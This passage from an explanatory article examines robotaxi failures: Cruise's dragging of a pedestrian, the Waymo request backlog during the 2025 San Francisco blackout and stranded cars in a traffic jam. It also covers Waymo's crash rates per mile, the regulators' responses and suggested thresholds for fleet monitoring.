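| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends commands to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her, and its front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
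| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over and drags her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 |

The car would have avoided its first impact with the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, but it waited about half a second and travelled some 14 feet in that time. Its software had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility.

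After the impact, the car stopped for a twentieth of a second. It had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it began to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres). Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found three errors behind this decision: the car was wrong about the woman's location, which part of the car had hit her, and its own location.

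Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the minimum. Pulling over is a sensible backup action after a scrape in traffic. But a backup action is safe only when it starts from a state its designers had in mind, and here the car's estimate of its state was wrong.

Checking each step against the car's model of its surroundings would not have helped. The model did not include a person under the car, so a safety filter using it would have approved the whole manoeuvre. At Autoware's rate of about 33 commands a second, no single command would have moved the car more than about 10 centimetres.

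The car never detected that it was dragging someone. The software slowed the car to a halt because one of its wheels was slipping. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision it detects, and that it not move until it knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. He suspects that Cruise's designers were reacting to public criticism of earlier robotaxis for stalling and blocking traffic. If so, designing the car to avoid blocking traffic made it more likely to move while someone was underneath.

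The records of the crash were incomplete too. Three minutes after the impact, the car sent the remote centre a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging. Cruise initially graded the crash as minor, and its first report to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging. Cruise said its lawyers found that staff had played, or tried to play, the full video for officials but had not mentioned the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and the company eventually stopped operating.

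Koopman warns that the technical report is heavily redacted in places. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

### When many cars wait at once

Koopman's remedy, waiting for a person, caused a different problem two years later. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark over a large area. Waymo robotaxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

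A Waymo car is designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a large power outage, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

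Waymo (2026) gives a more detailed timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began to return cars to the depot because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal. At about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

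By then the delays were affecting the emergency services. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5.46 p.m. the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. He sent five such messages in three hours. At 8.24 p.m. she replied that all the locations had been clear since before 7 p.m. In its filing, Waymo says it can't speculate about what first responders experienced, but knows of two cars that they moved by hand.

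Also according to the filing, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The commission defines these as stops in which a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Together the stops lasted at least 53 hours. That total overstates the cars' effect on traffic in one respect, because Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion or a difficult merge. But the commission had also asked how long the stops lasted, and Waymo gave only the two-minute minimum.

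### How reasonable stops add up

A car that waits a minute at a dark intersection does little harm, probably less than one that crosses at the wrong moment. Problems arise when requests come in faster than people can answer them.

Suppose ten remote workers each need half a minute per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. If 18 requests arrive each minute, the workers keep up. If 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute, even though each car is behaving as it did the day before. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the latest one will wait seven and a half minutes. In the fading-effect test, the backlog has *a* = 1 for as long as the overload lasts.

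Cars usually need help at different times and for different reasons, but in a blackout they all need it at once for the same reason, so staffing based on the average number of requests fails when the streets are most crowded. Stopped cars can also block each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith describes seeing this in pictures from the day of the blackout. Freeing the cars may require moving particular ones first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also speculates that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

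William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, sided with Waymo and told the San Francisco Chronicle that the cars could have cleared the jams if they had been free to proceed without confirmation. Dropping the confirmation check would have removed the backlog, but the risk of doing so is hard to judge. Even 7,000 crossings without a crash would show only that the crash rate is probably below about one in 2,300, and remote workers had confirmed some of those crossings.

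Waymo has instead tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets its cars cross dark signals with fewer confirmations. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. As Waymo describes it, the alert counts only requests about signals, so a surge of requests about flooded streets might not trigger it.

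Critics were more worried about a larger emergency. Koopman, quoted in Cyprus Mail, said regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator who is quoted in the same article, wants rules that ensure backup remote staff. Both think companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. This is reasonable, since a test of one car can't reveal a shortage of remote workers. Smith adds that if the outage had cut off wireless communication, the cars could not have received any help. He has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a lower limit, because a car that simply stops in a traffic lane shouldn't count as safe.

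### What regulators decided

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars are safe enough for public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. Both said after the blackout that they were looking into it.

In 2026, Waymo applied to the California Public Utilities Commission to extend its service to more of the state. San Diego's public transport agency protested that stalled robotaxis could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the blackout. In May, the commission's staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during operational disruptions. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that the staff approved the expansion on 14 August. They set the protest aside because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on public roads, and broader policy belongs in the commission's separate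 rulemaking.

That rulemaking had not settled the question either. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated 4 September, covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, airports and similar administrative matters. It has no legal force unless the commission votes for it, and would leave the proceeding open. Waymo had argued in its January filing that the blackout raised no issues that the rulemaking needed to address.

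The DMV acted more firmly over a different problem, barring Waymo from California's freeways in November 2026 after robotaxis drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) places the recent incidents on Highway 101. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo had itself suspended freeway trips in the Bay Area and three other places in May after a similar incident.

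### Running out of charge in a traffic jam

A further case, from the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, involves gradual battery depletion. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars stopped in the road in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and that staff and the fire department took several hours to clear them. The evidence is weaker than for the blackout because Trock relies on news reports and social media posts. The headline and opening also state that batteries ran out, but Trock later writes only that the cars "apparently" exhausted them.

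The mechanism is at least plausible. Suppose a car has 12 kilowatt-hours left, needs 4 to reach its depot, and uses 2 an hour while stationary to run its computers and air conditioning. After four hours in a jam, it has just enough left for the drive back. A check based only on distance would now send it to the depot, but the car is stuck in the jam and its battery runs out two hours later.

The delivery robot could always turn back, so it only had to compare its charge with the distance home. A car in traffic also needs enough charge for the longest jam it might meet. The car in the example would need 16 kilowatt-hours before entering the area to allow for six hours at a standstill, so it should have refused the trip. Once one car stops for good, the cars behind it wait longer and use more charge.

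The example is also a reason to treat the reports with care. Witnesses described cars that had not moved for up to 20 minutes, but a car stopped for that long would use only about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour. Any car that ran out of charge had probably waited much longer or was already low when the jam began.

### Crash rates per mile

None of these events is good evidence of how often robotaxis crash. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

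A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how far chance might have shifted a result. Waymo's charts show its intervals as error bars. The intervals below are approximate. They come from applying the exact Poisson method, a standard way to handle counts of rare events, to the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply. They leave out chance variation in the human rate, which is small because that rate is based on billions of miles.

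| Outcome | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo also reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. The reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions, at 48 per cent, and these make up almost half of the injury crashes.

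The result depends on how Waymo calculates the human rate, which comes from police reports and estimates of miles driven. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The data don't allow an adjustment for time of day, and the comparison group includes drunk and tired drivers. That is the right group for estimating the effect on present traffic, but the reduction would be smaller if the comparison were with careful, sober drivers.

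The figure for serious injuries is the most fragile because it is based on about three crashes. Two additional serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 per cent. Waymo identifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

The methods have passed peer review, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covers the first 56.7 million miles. But this is Waymo's own research. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is more independent, although it had to use Waymo's mileage figures, and Waymo quotes an IIHS officer among its research partners.

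IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. From the crash reports, the researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. Calculated as in the table, the 95 per cent interval for that reduction is about 59 to 75 per cent. The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

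The results varied by city. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where few miles were driven. Waymo claims 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash, but a single percentage for "safety" would hide a large difference.

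IIHS concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

### What the crash rates leave out

A fire engine stuck behind a robotaxi doesn't count as a crash, and neither do the 1,593 stops in the blackout or the hours lost by the people behind them. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. If one of the drivers who swerved around a stopped robotaxi had hit a third car, Waymo's rate would not include that crash. Police data also leave out untouched vehicles, so the same rule applies to human drivers, but it favours robotaxis if they stop in traffic lanes more often than people do.

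A crash also counts only once, at the level of its worst injury. If a car seriously injures someone and then drags them, the dragging adds nothing to the rate, so another accident like Cruise's would look the same in these statistics as a single impact. The human benchmark excludes freeways too, so the comparison can't show whether the DMV was right to bar Waymo from them.

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that collected hundreds of incidents from police reports, complaints, lawsuits and videos. Waymo cars had allegedly entered construction zones, driven into flooded streets and failed to yield to pedestrians. City leaders in Austin said the cars had obstructed emergency crews, including during the response to a mass shooting. Waymo replied that such incidents occur in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

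Waymo may be right about the fraction, but no one can confirm or refute it from a collection of incidents without a count of miles. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Delays to emergency services would have to do a great deal of harm to cancel that benefit, and someone would have to count the delays to find out whether they do.

### What an operator should record

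Operators need totals at several levels, because a total at one level can miss a problem that is obvious at another. The 1,593 stops in the blackout averaged about two per car, so a rule that withdrew any car after five stops in a day might not have withdrawn any, even though the fleet was in serious trouble. The thresholds below are suggestions based on the cases.

| Level | What to record | When to stop |
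|---|---|---|
| Run | contacts, all movement after a contact, time stopped in a traffic lane, remaining charge | after any contact, until a person confirms that the car can move safely |
| Vehicle | requests for help, wheel slip, sensor errors and near misses since the last inspection | when the count reaches a set limit, until someone has inspected the car |
| Fleet | unanswered requests, the longest wait, the number of cars stopped in traffic | when the wait reaches two minutes, accept no new trips |
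| Place | cars stopped on the same street, delayed emergency vehicles, closed lanes entered | after the first delayed emergency vehicle, keep other cars away |

A fleet threshold has to take effect early, because stopping a fleet also takes time and road space. In the example with ten remote workers, eight minutes after the overload begins, 40 cars are in the queue and the wait reaches two minutes. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests rose far above normal. After 55 minutes, the queue in the example would contain 275 cars. Sending hundreds of cars home at once would fill the streets, so Waymo had its cars park first and brought them back in waves.

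The operator should resume accepting trips only when the cause of the queue is gone. If it accepts new trips as soon as the wait drops below two minutes, while the signals are still dark, the queue will grow again. The DMV's freeway order follows this rule, since it stays in force until Waymo has corrected the faults.

Waymo advises the public to look at crashes per mile instead of total crashes, because a growing fleet will have more crashes even if it drives more safely. This is sound advice for comparing drivers, but a fire department has to deal with the total number of incidents. If blocked streets per mile fall by half while the fleet drives four times as far in the same city, the department encounters twice as many blocked streets.

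Some of the entries have to come from outside the company. A stopped car may not detect that the vehicle behind it is a fire engine on a call, so the operator should collect reports of delays from dispatchers and match them with its own logs. Where several companies use the same streets, each has data only on its own cars, and a city or state agency would have to add up the stops. The agency would need regular figures from every company, and the public would need access to those figures to check the total. Waymo published its total for the blackout voluntarily, but it reserved the right to keep the stoppage data in its quarterly reports confidential.
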